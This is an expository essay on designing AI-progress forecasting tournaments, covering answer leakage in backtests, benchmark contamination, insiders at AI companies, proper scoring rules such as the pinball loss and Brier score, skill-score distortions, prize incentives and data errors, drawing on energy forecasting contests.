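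A language model may have read about the outcome during training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore anything after a cutoff date doesn't work, because models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent. It proposes splitting a model's reasoning into single claims and basing the forecast only on those that software can trace to before the cutoff. It is harder to check whether this also removes hunches that the model never states.

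Testing only on events after a model's stated knowledge cutoff doesn't guarantee a clean test either, because companies state cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that the press was already discussing a visit in October, so the model may have guessed.

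The release date is a safer limit because a model's weights rarely change after release, but the company's standing instructions to the model can still contain newer facts. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude, whose cutoff was November 2024, mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

Web search can also leak answers, even when it is restricted to pages dated before the event. Site owners update pages without changing the date that a search engine's filter relies on. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to the months before the announcement. The search returned a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted the prize. Correctly dated pages can leak too, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" restricted to 2018 and earlier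 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four defences used together: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that screens the results for leaks, date limits on the other tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. But filtering can make a question easier than it was at the time. Suppose an article reported that a deal was likely, and the newspaper later updated it to say the deal had collapsed. A filter that discards the article because of the update also discards the misleading original, which a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured leaks through Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters, and its findings favour searching a stored copy of the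 web from the right date instead.

The choice of questions can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. An AI system that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can work out that the answer is no. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

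Testing contestants only on questions that have already resolved can leak the answers. Load forecasting avoids this problem because every hour has a load and nobody picks the hours by their outcome. Questions about AI progress are unusually exposed to it because so many ask whether something will happen before a distant year. Of the questions of the form "Will an AI system do X before 2035?" that have resolved by now, nearly all will have resolved yes, because a no generally can't be confirmed until 2035. A model that always forecast rapid progress would score very well on that set. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the tester could by now have verified every possible answer, which would exclude all of these.

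Writing questions afterwards from news reports is no safer, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got more than 80% right on one set of yes-or-no questions written this way. One question in the set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

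Some evidence suggests that careful backtests leak little. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models short news summaries for two sets of Metaculus questions. For 334 questions, she collected the news after the events and filtered it by date. For another 130, she collected it on the day each question opened, so it could not contain the answer. The models did not do significantly better on the first set.

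However, the comparison could not have detected a moderate leak. Lu used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Her best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135 with a standard error of about 0.010. On 130 questions the standard error would be about 0.016, so the two scores would have to differ by more than 0.036 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. A leak that improved o3's score by a fifth would probably have gone unnoticed.

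*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) covers how to measure the leak and adjust scores for it. Such an adjustment may be good enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a system, but for a published ranking it is better to ask only about the future, as Karger and colleagues did with ForecastBench. They also did this because a fixed set of past questions becomes useless whenever developers release models trained on later data. AI systems can still copy forecasts that people have published on the same live questions, so a good score doesn't prove that a system can forecast independently.

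### When a leak changes the outcome

In an energy contest, a leak improves a contestant's forecast but doesn't affect how much electricity anybody uses. In a tournament that asks for the best score on an AI benchmark at the end of the year, leaked test questions can change the number being forecast. If the questions get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can memorise the answers and score higher without a matching rise in ability.

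Suppose an AI benchmark has 500 questions and a model could solve 40% of them unaided. If 100 of the questions were in its training data and it memorized their answers, it gets those 100 right and 160 of the other 400, for a score of 52%. A forecaster who predicted 40% would be off by 12 points despite judging the model's ability correctly, while one who predicted 52% would get a perfect score, perhaps because they overestimated how capable models would become.

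Karger and colleagues cite several studies that found significant evidence of contamination or memorisation in popular models. They also point out that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their results, and that subtler kinds of manipulation are hard to spot. A company can also contaminate its training data by accident, since people copy test questions onto ordinary web pages.

The natural remedy is to resolve the tournament question on an AI benchmark whose questions the maintainers never publish, much as ASHRAE used unpublished readings from 2018. This approach has the same weakness as the site with the API, because the maintainers may wrongly think their questions are private. Whenever a company runs its own model on the test, the questions pass through the company's computers. A company that can submit unlimited versions of a model and see each score can also probe the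 test as contestants probe a leaderboard.

Limiting the number of attempts helps against probing. The strictest protection against contamination is to write new questions after a model's release, when its weights are fixed. But the maintainers then have to show that this year's questions are as hard as last year's, because otherwise a higher score could just mean an easier test. Where that is too difficult, organisers could ask for forecasts of both the public and the held-out score. In the invented example these would be 52% and about 40%, and readers could use the gap to judge how much of the apparent progress to discount.

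### Insiders at AI companies

Staff at an AI company often know how a model scores before the public knows the model exists. If a company finished training a model in October, some of its employees may already know the answer to a question about the best score on 31 December. For them, the question is closer to a replay of past data than to a live forecast. A question is live for everyone only if its outcome does not yet exist anywhere, even unpublished.

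The documented cases come from prediction markets, where people bet money on events. In December 2025 a handful of accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The winnings alone don't prove insider trading, since rumours often circulate before a release.

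OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report in Wired, adds that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales looked at signs such as account age and bet size. These would also pick out some lucky newcomers and miss insiders careful enough to avoid them, so the true number could be lower or higher.

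In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer over Polymarket trades that had allegedly made $1.2 million. The bets show how large an insider's advantage can be, though they weren't about AI. According to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), prosecutors allege that he had seen Google's internal data on the most-searched people of 2025 and bet on the singer D4vd when most traders gave him almost no chance. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that he was charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and did not enter a plea at his first court appearance.

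One such surprise could decide a small tournament. Suppose an insider knows that an event will happen and gives it a 100% chance, while everyone else gives it 5%. On that question, the others get a Brier score of 0.90 and the insider gets a perfect 0. Averaged over 38 questions, as in the XPT, that puts the insider 0.024 ahead. In Lu's test, the best of the 12 models was 0.019 ahead of the third best.

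In 2019, Kaggle required contestants to share any outside data they used. Staff at AI companies can't follow such a rule, because their employers forbid them to share what they know, and they can't ignore it when they forecast. A tournament can instead ask every forecaster to declare, for each question, whether they have seen unpublished information that bears on the answer. Some people will lie, but they will be much less tempted to for a better rank or a share of a modest prize than for a million dollars. Organisers who invite their panellists also know where those panellists work, which Polymarket's public record of trades doesn't show.

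Once insiders have declared themselves, organisers can score them separately. GEFCom2017's restricted and open-data tracks are a useful model. An AI tournament should classify insiders by question rather than by person, because someone at Google DeepMind may know a great deal about Google's next model and nothing unpublished about OpenAI's. If insiders regularly beat outsiders on questions about their own companies, the gap would show how far public knowledge lags behind what the companies know, and would be worth publishing for its own sake.

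Separate tracks for insiders and outsiders have drawbacks. Only a few people may have inside knowledge on any one question, so any comparison between the tracks would be noisy. Publishing the insiders' forecasts could also reveal their employers' secrets, and the employers might then stop them from taking part. Organisers could hold back the insiders' forecasts until each question resolves, but policymakers would then lose the early warning they provide.

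Whether insider knowledge is a problem depends on what the tournament is for. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi, a rival market, have courted people with inside information, claiming that their bets provide a useful signal. The claim has some merit, because a large bet by an insider visibly moves the price. But the people on the other side of the bet lose money to the insider, and by June 2026 ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) was describing a race among prediction markets to curb insider trading. In a tournament the insider takes nobody's money, but if the organisers keep forecasts sealed until the question resolves, the public doesn't learn anything from the insider either.

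A government that wants the best estimate of next year's AI capabilities should want insiders to take part. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts would be worse if it left out the people closest to the work. Similarly, a grid operator would want to hear from an engineer who knew that a large factory was about to close.

Insider knowledge is a problem when organisers use the ranking to decide whose judgment to trust on other questions. Knowing one release date in advance doesn't show skill at forecasting regulation or what AI will be able to do in 2035. Insider knowledge also makes it harder to compare groups. If industry experts beat superforecasters on questions about next month's models, the scores can't show whether the experts had better judgment or just better access to inside information.

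AI company employees' advantage from inside knowledge should shrink as the lead time grows, because they can see the models their company is training now but not those it will train in three years. Organisers could include everyone's forecasts in the combined estimate they give to policymakers, but rank each forecaster only on questions where they declared no inside knowledge. An OpenAI engineer could then still earn a high rank fairly, through questions about Google's models and European law.

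## Scoring probability forecasts

A ranking can mislead even when nobody has the answers in advance, because some scoring methods reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. A proper scoring rule, such as the pinball loss, removes that incentive for anyone who wants the best average score. But organisers often rank teams by a ratio of scores or pay only the top few, and either choice can bring the incentive back.

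### The pinball loss

Suppose a forecaster has to give a 90% quantile for the best score on an AI benchmark at the end of the year, and answers 80. For a forecast *q* of the quantile with target probability *α*, and an outcome *y*, the pinball loss is

*α*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*, and (1 − *α*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*.

Suppose the forecast for the 90% quantile is 80. If the best score is 70, the forecast was 10 points too high and the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. If the best score is 95, the forecast was 15 points too low and the loss is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Each point the outcome lands above the forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as each point below it, which offsets the outcome landing above a 90% quantile only one time in ten, as it should.

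To see why the rule is proper, suppose the forecaster considers raising *q* by a tiny amount. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability, as the forecaster sees it, that the outcome falls below *q*. If it does, the higher forecast costs an extra 1 − *α* per point, and if it doesn't, the higher forecast saves *α* per point. So the expected loss changes at the rate

(1 − *α*)*F*(*q*) − *α*(1 − *F*(*q*)) = *F*(*q*) − *α*.

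The rate is negative while *F*(*q*) is below *α* and positive once *F*(*q*) is above *α*, so the expected loss is lowest where *F*(*q*) = *α*, which is the true quantile. A forecaster who thinks the score has an 85% chance of being below 80 can lower the expected loss by answering a little more than 80.

The same arithmetic applies to preparing for the outcome. If an AI safety agency loses nine times as much from each missing tester as from each surplus one, it should hire up to the 90% quantile of its forecast for the number of testers it will need.

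Averaging the pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantiles gives roughly half the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, a standard score for a whole probability distribution. For every possible value *x*, the CRPS compares the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *x* with what happened (1 if it was, 0 if not). It squares each difference and adds up the squares over all values of *x*. If the forecast is a single number given with complete certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The score is in the same units as the forecast, such as points on an AI benchmark or megawatts.

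### Yes-or-no questions and single numbers

For a yes-or-no question, the squared difference is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². Its derivative with respect to *f* is 2(*f* − *p*), so reporting *p* minimizes it. The CRPS is the integral over *x* of the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most *x*?"

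The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% get Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.98, but logarithmic scores of 2.3 and 4.6. A forecast of 0% gets an infinite loss, which no later success can make up for, so organisers who use the logarithmic score usually limit how close to 0% or 100% a forecast can be. The choice between the two scores matters most for very small probabilities, such as those of AI catastrophes.

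Contests that ask for a single number also need a target, such as the median or the mean, though organisers don't always state it. The absolute error is twice the pinball loss at 50%, so forecasters scored on it do best by giving their median. Under squared error, they do best by giving their mean. The post-COVID contest of 2021 ranked teams by average absolute error, so the target was the median load.

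ASHRAE's 2019 contest used the root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE:

√[ (1/*n*) Σ (ln(*p* + 1) − ln(*a* + 1))² ],

where *p* is the prediction, *a* the actual reading and *n* the number of readings. Here the best answer is an average on a logarithmic scale. Miller and colleagues explain that they wanted to stop the largest meters from dominating the score, and that the terms of their non-profit contest on Kaggle did not let them write a metric of their own.

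The best single forecast can differ widely from one score to another. Suppose a forecaster thinks the longest task an AI system can complete at the end of the year is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 90 hours. The best answer is 20 hours under absolute error, 40 under squared error and about 26 under squared logarithmic error. If an AI tournament asks for "your best estimate" without naming the score, some people will give a median and others a mean, and the ranking will partly reflect how they read the question.

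A logarithmic score also changes which mistakes matter. The winning RMSLE of 1.231 corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of about 3.4, but a few large misses can account for much of that. If the forecast was 100, a meter that reads 0 contributes a log error of 4.6, while one that reads 110 contributes less than 0.1. Cleaning the data was therefore especially valuable, and two of the five winning entries removed runs of zeros before training.

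### What the quantiles leave out

GEFCom2014's organisers averaged the pinball loss over 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, according to the announcement in R-bloggers' *Global energy forecasting competitions*. HEFTcom used nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%.

Nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, don't show how far outside that range a team thinks output could fall. Two teams could submit the same nine quantiles and get the same score, even if one thinks output has a 5% chance of exceeding the 90% quantile by at least 300 megawatt-hours and the other thinks it will never exceed it by more than 20. If the forecasts were calibrated, output would have fallen outside this range in about 860 of HEFTcom's 4,320 half-hours.

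Scoring 99 quantiles still puts little weight on the extremes. Suppose the outcome follows a bell curve and the forecaster knows the curve exactly. The 18 quantiles below 10% or above 90% then account for only about 6% of the total loss. If the forecaster mistakenly gives the 95% quantile as the 99% quantile, so that a supposed 1-in-100 event happens one time in 20, the average loss rises by about 0.04%. The gap between closely matched teams can easily be larger than that, so nobody has much reason to work on the extremes.

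Grid operators can often accept this because they keep reserves for rare hours. In AI forecasting, a sudden jump in capability may be the outcome that governments most need to hear about. The pinball loss is proper for each quantile separately, so organisers can give the 95% and 99% quantiles extra weight without changing a forecaster's best report for any quantile, as long as they fix the weights beforehand. But very few outcomes exceed a 99% quantile, so scores that weight the tail heavily need a great many questions to be informative.

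The pinball loss has no upper limit, so a single typing mistake can ruin an entry. On 16 May 2024 a HEFTcom team called ProbProfit submitted one bad number, the 40% quantile for 22:00. Browell and colleagues report a loss of about 10¹⁴ megawatt-hours for that half-hour, which raised the team's three-month average to 2.6 billion. Without it, the average would have been 29.47, between the teams that came 12th and 13th. The wind farm and solar panels together can produce about 1,800 megawatt-hours in half an hour, so an automatic check could have rejected the number. An AI tournament can easily run similar checks to reject benchmark scores above 100% and any 90% quantile below the same forecaster's median.

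### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, 90% of outcomes should fall below the 90% quantiles. Browell and colleagues checked this for HEFTcom with reliability diagrams, which plot the share of outcomes below each quantile against its stated probability. Most of the top five teams were calibrated, but UI BUD, which came second, was not. It consistently forecast too much power, especially at night, when only the wind farm was producing. The organisers suggest that the damaged export cable may be responsible, because the training data contained no similar period of restricted output.

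UI BUD still had an average pinball loss of 23.18 megawatt-hours, against 22.18 for the winner, SVK. UI BUD had the lowest loss of any team by day, 30.60 to SVK's 30.88, but a higher loss than SVK overnight, 15.74 to 13.48. A biased forecast can score well if it tracks changes in the outcome closely enough.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can score worse than a poorly calibrated one. Suppose twenty yes-or-no questions resolve, ten of them yes. Ines says 50% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25. Tom says 70% on ten questions, of which nine resolve yes, and 20% on the other ten, of which one does. He is too cautious in both groups, but his Brier score is 0.115. If he had said 90% and 10%, it would have been 0.09, so poor calibration added only 0.025 to his score. Ines's score is much worse because she can't tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

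Tom's mistake is also easier to correct. Anyone who knows his record can move his forecasts further from 50%, but no adjustment can make Ines's forecasts informative. An organiser should therefore publish calibration beside the score but shouldn't rank forecasters by calibration, since that would put Ines first.

Such a repair needs a record of similar forecasts, which is hard to get in AI tournaments. Splitting the Brier score into parts, as in the example, is simple when people repeatedly forecast the same kind of event, such as rain. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that the usual methods don't readily carry over to tournaments with mixed topics, unequal weights and forecasts that people can update. A superforecaster may be too cautious about AI benchmarks and too bold about regulation, and the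 two errors can cancel out in a chart that combines them.

HEFTcom's simulated bidding also provides a rare check on whether better scores led to better decisions. Among teams with a pinball loss below 31, excluding one outlier, each megawatt-hour reduction in loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months. Bidding strategy also mattered. The teams with the best strategies earned more than £500,000 extra from the same forecasts, and LSEG Power Team came sixth in forecasting but 13th in trading.

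### Dividing by the reference forecast

GEFCom's organisers ranked teams by how much their pinball loss improved on that of a reference forecast. In 2014 they calculated each task's percentage improvement over a forecast that gave the previous year's load for all 99 quantiles, then took a weighted average of the percentages. In 2017 they again calculated the improvement separately for each forecast period. Percentages are easier to understand than megawatts, and they let a small zone count as much as a large one.

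Averaging percentages is a problem because the reference forecast's loss depends on the outcome, which forecasters don't know when they submit. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best score on an AI benchmark will be 80 with a probability of 60% and 50 with a probability of 40%. The reference forecast is this year's score, 40. Under absolute error she should answer 80, her median. The table gives her skill score if the organisers calculate it for this question alone.

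| Her answer | Skill if the outcome is 50 | Skill if the outcome is 80 | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −200% | 100% | −20% |
| 50 | 100% | 25% | 55% |

She does much better by answering 50, the outcome she thinks less likely. A 30-point miss is three times the reference forecast's error if the outcome is 50, but only three-quarters of it if the outcome is 80. Dividing by the reference forecast's error gives extra weight to outcomes where that error is small. If an AI tournament uses "no change" as its reference forecast, as many would, this rule favours people who predict slow progress, whether or not they believe it.

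*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that the percentage improvement over a reference forecast, which weather forecasters commonly use, is not a proper score. The paper describes an alternative that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994, which divides the improvement by an amount that depends on whether the forecast is above or below the reference probability, not on the outcome. According to *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), Winkler's score stays proper if the reference forecast is constant.

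A simpler remedy is to add up each forecaster's losses over all the questions and divide once at the end. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026), a paper on electricity prices, calculates its skill score from average losses in this way. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) explains that a skill score built from expected scores ranks forecasters in the same order as the underlying scores and preserves forecasters' incentive to be honest. With real data, this guarantee holds only approximately, and *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) limits it to large test samples.

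The required sample size depends on whether the outcomes move together. Suppose the tournament has 20 independent questions like the one above. The reference forecast's total error is then about 542 if this question's outcome is 50 and about 572 if it is 80. These totals are so close that the forecaster would change her answer only if she put the chance of 80 between 50% and 51%. Now suppose that a single breakthrough decides all 20 questions. The total error is then either 200 or 800, and the distortion is as large as it was with one question. AI questions fall between these cases, probably closer to the second than you would expect from their number.

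GEFCom's tasks have the same weakness. Each one covered about 720 hours, and the organisers pooled the losses within a task before dividing. But if January is much colder than the January before, last year's load is a poor guide to most of those hours. A team could have exploited this by moving its quantiles towards last year's load, though there's no sign that the leading teams did so. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression for GEFCom2014* describes a winning entry by Stephen Haben and Georgios Giasemidis, who chose among their methods by pinball loss on earlier tasks.

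Averaging percentage improvements can also change who wins, even when every team reports the forecast it believes. Suppose the reference forecast has a loss of 10 in one month and 20 in the next. Team A's losses are 5 and 14, and Team B's are 7 and 11. Team A wins on average improvement, with 40% to Team B's 37.5%, but Team B has the lower total loss, 18 compared with 19.

Organisers can avoid these problems by subtracting the reference forecast's loss instead of dividing by it, because a forecaster can't affect the amount subtracted. To put different questions on one scale, they can divide by a number they know in advance, such as the reference forecast's average error in earlier years. The same applies to combining lead times, as in the example of Ruth, Omar and Lise. It is safer to pool the losses over many questions at each lead time before calculating a skill score.

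Some tournaments have a similar problem because the weight of a forecast depends on when the question closes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, and that someone with correct beliefs could gain by entering a much higher probability. Averaging a score over the time a question stays open can have this effect. Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a certain model within two quarters, and the chance is 20% in each quarter if it hasn't happened yet. The true probability at the start is 36%. If the model comes out in the first quarter, the question closes and the first forecast makes up the whole score. Otherwise it makes up half. The first forecast with the best expected score is then about 47%. Organisers can fix this by giving every quarter the weight it would have had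 if the question had stayed open.

### Prizes for the top few

A proper score guarantees honesty only if forecasters want the best average score. Someone who wants to come first can gain by exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but that doesn't matter to her if only the winner gets a prize.

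Andrew Landgraf did something like this when he won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that won prizes.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the problem can persist however many questions there are, although organisers sometimes assume that enough questions will remove it. In their example, the best forecaster knows that the probability of each event is either 10% or 90%, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she honestly gives the likelier result of each event 90%, she beats the rivals' Brier score of 0.25 as long as fewer than 30% of the events go the other way. If she says 70% instead, her expected score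 is worse, but she wins as long as fewer than 40% do.

With many independent events she gains very little from this, since she will hardly ever be wrong so often. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's entry well. Those conditions describe a close contest, such as the top of HEFTcom's table. HEFTcom's prizes were also small, at $1,000 to $3,000 for each of the top three places in a track. Contestants at the bottom of a table are more tempted by long-shot gambles, which can succeed in a tournament with 38 outcomes.

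Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen describe a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize. The first round drew very few forecasts, and the organisers then required each participant to post at least three comments. Participants still knew that explaining their reasoning would help their competitors, and one of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that this was a reason for commenting less. The XPT's organisers partly avoided the problem by rewarding persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

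Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 does better to skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly, because their expected score on it is worse than 0.16. In an AI tournament, those are often the questions that most need an answer. If the organisers instead add up each person's advantage over the average participant, people do better by copying the crowd's forecast than by leaving a question blank. The cleanest solution is to have everyone answer the same questions, which is practical for an invited panel but less so for a public website.

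Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking a single winner can guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. They propose a lottery instead. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of the prize, which then rises or falls with the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. In the example above, if both forecasters are honest and the event happens, the one who said 80% has a 48.5% chance of the prize and the one who said 90% has 51.5%. If it doesn't happen, the chances are 58.5% and 41.5%. The first forecaster can't improve her overall chance by exaggerating.

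When there are several events, organisers run one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the method guarantees honesty only if learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others, and AI questions rarely meet that condition. Many contestants would also dislike losing a prize to a worse forecaster in a random draw. Monroe and colleagues note that organisers have seldom adopted such schemes.

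Paying every forecaster a small amount based on their score is closer to what the theory requires than awarding a single large prize. It costs more to administer and attracts less publicity, which is why companies such as Netflix preferred the prize. But publicity matters less for an invited panel of a few hundred people, and the organisers may already be paying everyone.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a simple average of forecasts is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they report honestly, under one common model of what forecasters know. This happens because averaging tends to pull probabilities too far towards the middle. They respond that better methods of combining forecasts correct for this and work best with honest reports. Organisers who want to know what each expert believes have another reason to prefer honesty.

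### Scores for AI tournaments

Energy organisers can score forecasts directly in megawatts, but AI quantities often need a different scale. Suppose a forecaster's 90% quantile for the length of task that AI systems can complete is 40 hours. The pinball loss is 3 if the outcome is 10 hours and 108 if it is 160 hours. On a scale that counts doublings, the losses are 0.2 and 1.8. If the tournament scores in hours, the loss from a single year of very fast progress could outweigh the losses from all the other questions.

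Scoring in doublings instead of hours doesn't change a forecaster's honest quantiles, because the 90% quantile of the number of doublings is the same point as the 90% quantile of the hours. The organisers can therefore ask for hours, which people understand, and score in doublings. They couldn't do this with means, as ASHRAE's RMSLE shows. For AI benchmarks close to their ceiling, it may similarly be better to score the share of questions that systems still get wrong, since going from 90% to 95% halves the errors.

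Dates are harder to score because the event may never happen. If someone thinks there's a 30% chance that no government will ever restrict the release of an AI model, their 90% quantile for the date doesn't exist, so organisers can't calculate its pinball loss. A question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page avoided this problem by splitting 2025 into quarters and adding the answer "Not before 2026". Every forecaster could then give probabilities adding up to 100%, and the organisers could settle the question on a known day.

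The score should account for the order of the quarters. Suppose the event happens in the fourth quarter, and forecasters A and B both gave that quarter 50%. A put the remaining 50% on the third quarter and B put it on the first. If the organisers add up the squared errors for each quarter, both get 0.5. If they instead add up the squared errors for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each quarter, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.75. This second method is the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for a few ordered answers. It is proper because it is a sum of Brier scores.

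ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, so a different problem arose there. The Brier score of a group of forecasters means little to most readers. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted as its main measure in March 2026:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

The index gives 50% to someone who always forecasts 50% and 100% to someone with perfect foresight. At the time, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 converted to 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 converted to 67.9%. An index of 70.6% means that a forecaster did as well as someone who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't, not that the forecaster got 70.6% of the questions right.

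Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. After two readers objected, they published a correction on 5 March 2026. For a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so forecasters maximise their expected index by reporting 0% or 100%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58% if they report 70%, but 70% if they report 100%. With ten independent questions, the best forecast to report is already very close to what the forecaster believes, and ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds. Its rankings were also unaffected, because the organisers take the square root only after averaging the Brier scores.

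A tournament on AI progress alone would have less protection against exaggerated forecasts. If ten questions all depend on one breakthrough, they behave like a single question, and forecasting 100% on all of them again gives the best expected index. Organisers can safely publish the index as a translation of the Brier score, but shouldn't base payments on it.

The choice of scale also affects how progress looks. Kučinskas and colleagues drew a straight line through the best AI systems' Brier scores, and it reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027. A straight line through the Brier Index for the same forecasts reached it in May 2027. Both dates appear to be too late, because several systems had probably caught up by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

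The gap between two forecasters can likewise look small or large depending on the score used. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gave an example in April 2026, when superforecasters still led on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives superforecasters an index score of 80.3% and the nearest AI system 75.8%. The corresponding Brier scores were about 0.039 and 0.059, so the company could also write that the AI system's error was 50% larger.

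Good Judgment's other complaint was that its clients mostly need a probability for each of several outcomes, or a range for a number, and ForecastBench offers neither. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have launched them by early December. Quantile questions would be especially useful for forecasting AI progress, where outcomes are scarce. If the only question is whether the best score will exceed 70, someone who expected 72 and someone who expected 95 may get the same Brier score when the outcome is 94. If forecasters instead give five or six quantiles, the organisers can tell the two apart with one question.

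## Defining the quantity and choosing a reference forecast

Organisers have to settle what the outcome was before they can score a forecast, and they need a reference forecast to calculate a skill score. Energy organisers have had trouble with both, even though both tasks look easy in load forecasting, where a meter supplies the outcome and a recent day's load can serve as the reference.

### Revisions and faults in energy data

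The operator of New England's grid publishes hourly demand and sometimes revises the figures later, while it settles what market participants owe each other. When the IEEE Working Group on Energy Forecasting announced GEFCom2017, it named the exact column of the operator's reports that it would use. It warned that the figures might change and said it would score forecasts against the version published at the time of evaluation. It didn't say when that would be, which hardly matters if revisions are small.

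The data for the 2019 ASHRAE contest contained mistakes. Miller and colleagues deliberately cleaned the readings only lightly, because people who work with building data have to clean it themselves. But they also failed to convert one data set properly to kilowatt-hours, and the times in the weather files didn't match the meters' local time. Contestants noticed both problems and shared code to correct them.

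A mistake in the units can outweigh every other source of error. Suppose a site's readings were recorded in thousands of British thermal units, a common measure in American buildings, instead of kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour equals 3.41 of these units, so a contestant who predicted the true kilowatt-hours perfectly would miss every reading by a factor of 3.41. On ASHRAE's logarithmic scale that is an error of about 1.23, the same as the winning team's error over the whole contest. If the holdout contains the same mistake, contestants have to predict the building's energy use and then convert it into the wrong unit.

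ASHRAE's contestants could find the errors because they had 20 million past readings to check. A forecaster answering a single question about AI has no comparable data, so the organisers have to find any errors before the question opens.

HEFTcom scored forecasts against an outcome that was partly an estimate. The company that settles Britain's electricity market publishes the output of the Hornsea 1 wind farm, but it has no figures for solar installations below a certain size. The organisers therefore used estimates of East England's solar output from a group called Sheffield Solar. A team that predicted the real solar output exactly could have lost points wherever the estimate was wrong. That risk was reasonable to accept because it gave the competition a single source that everyone knew about in advance.

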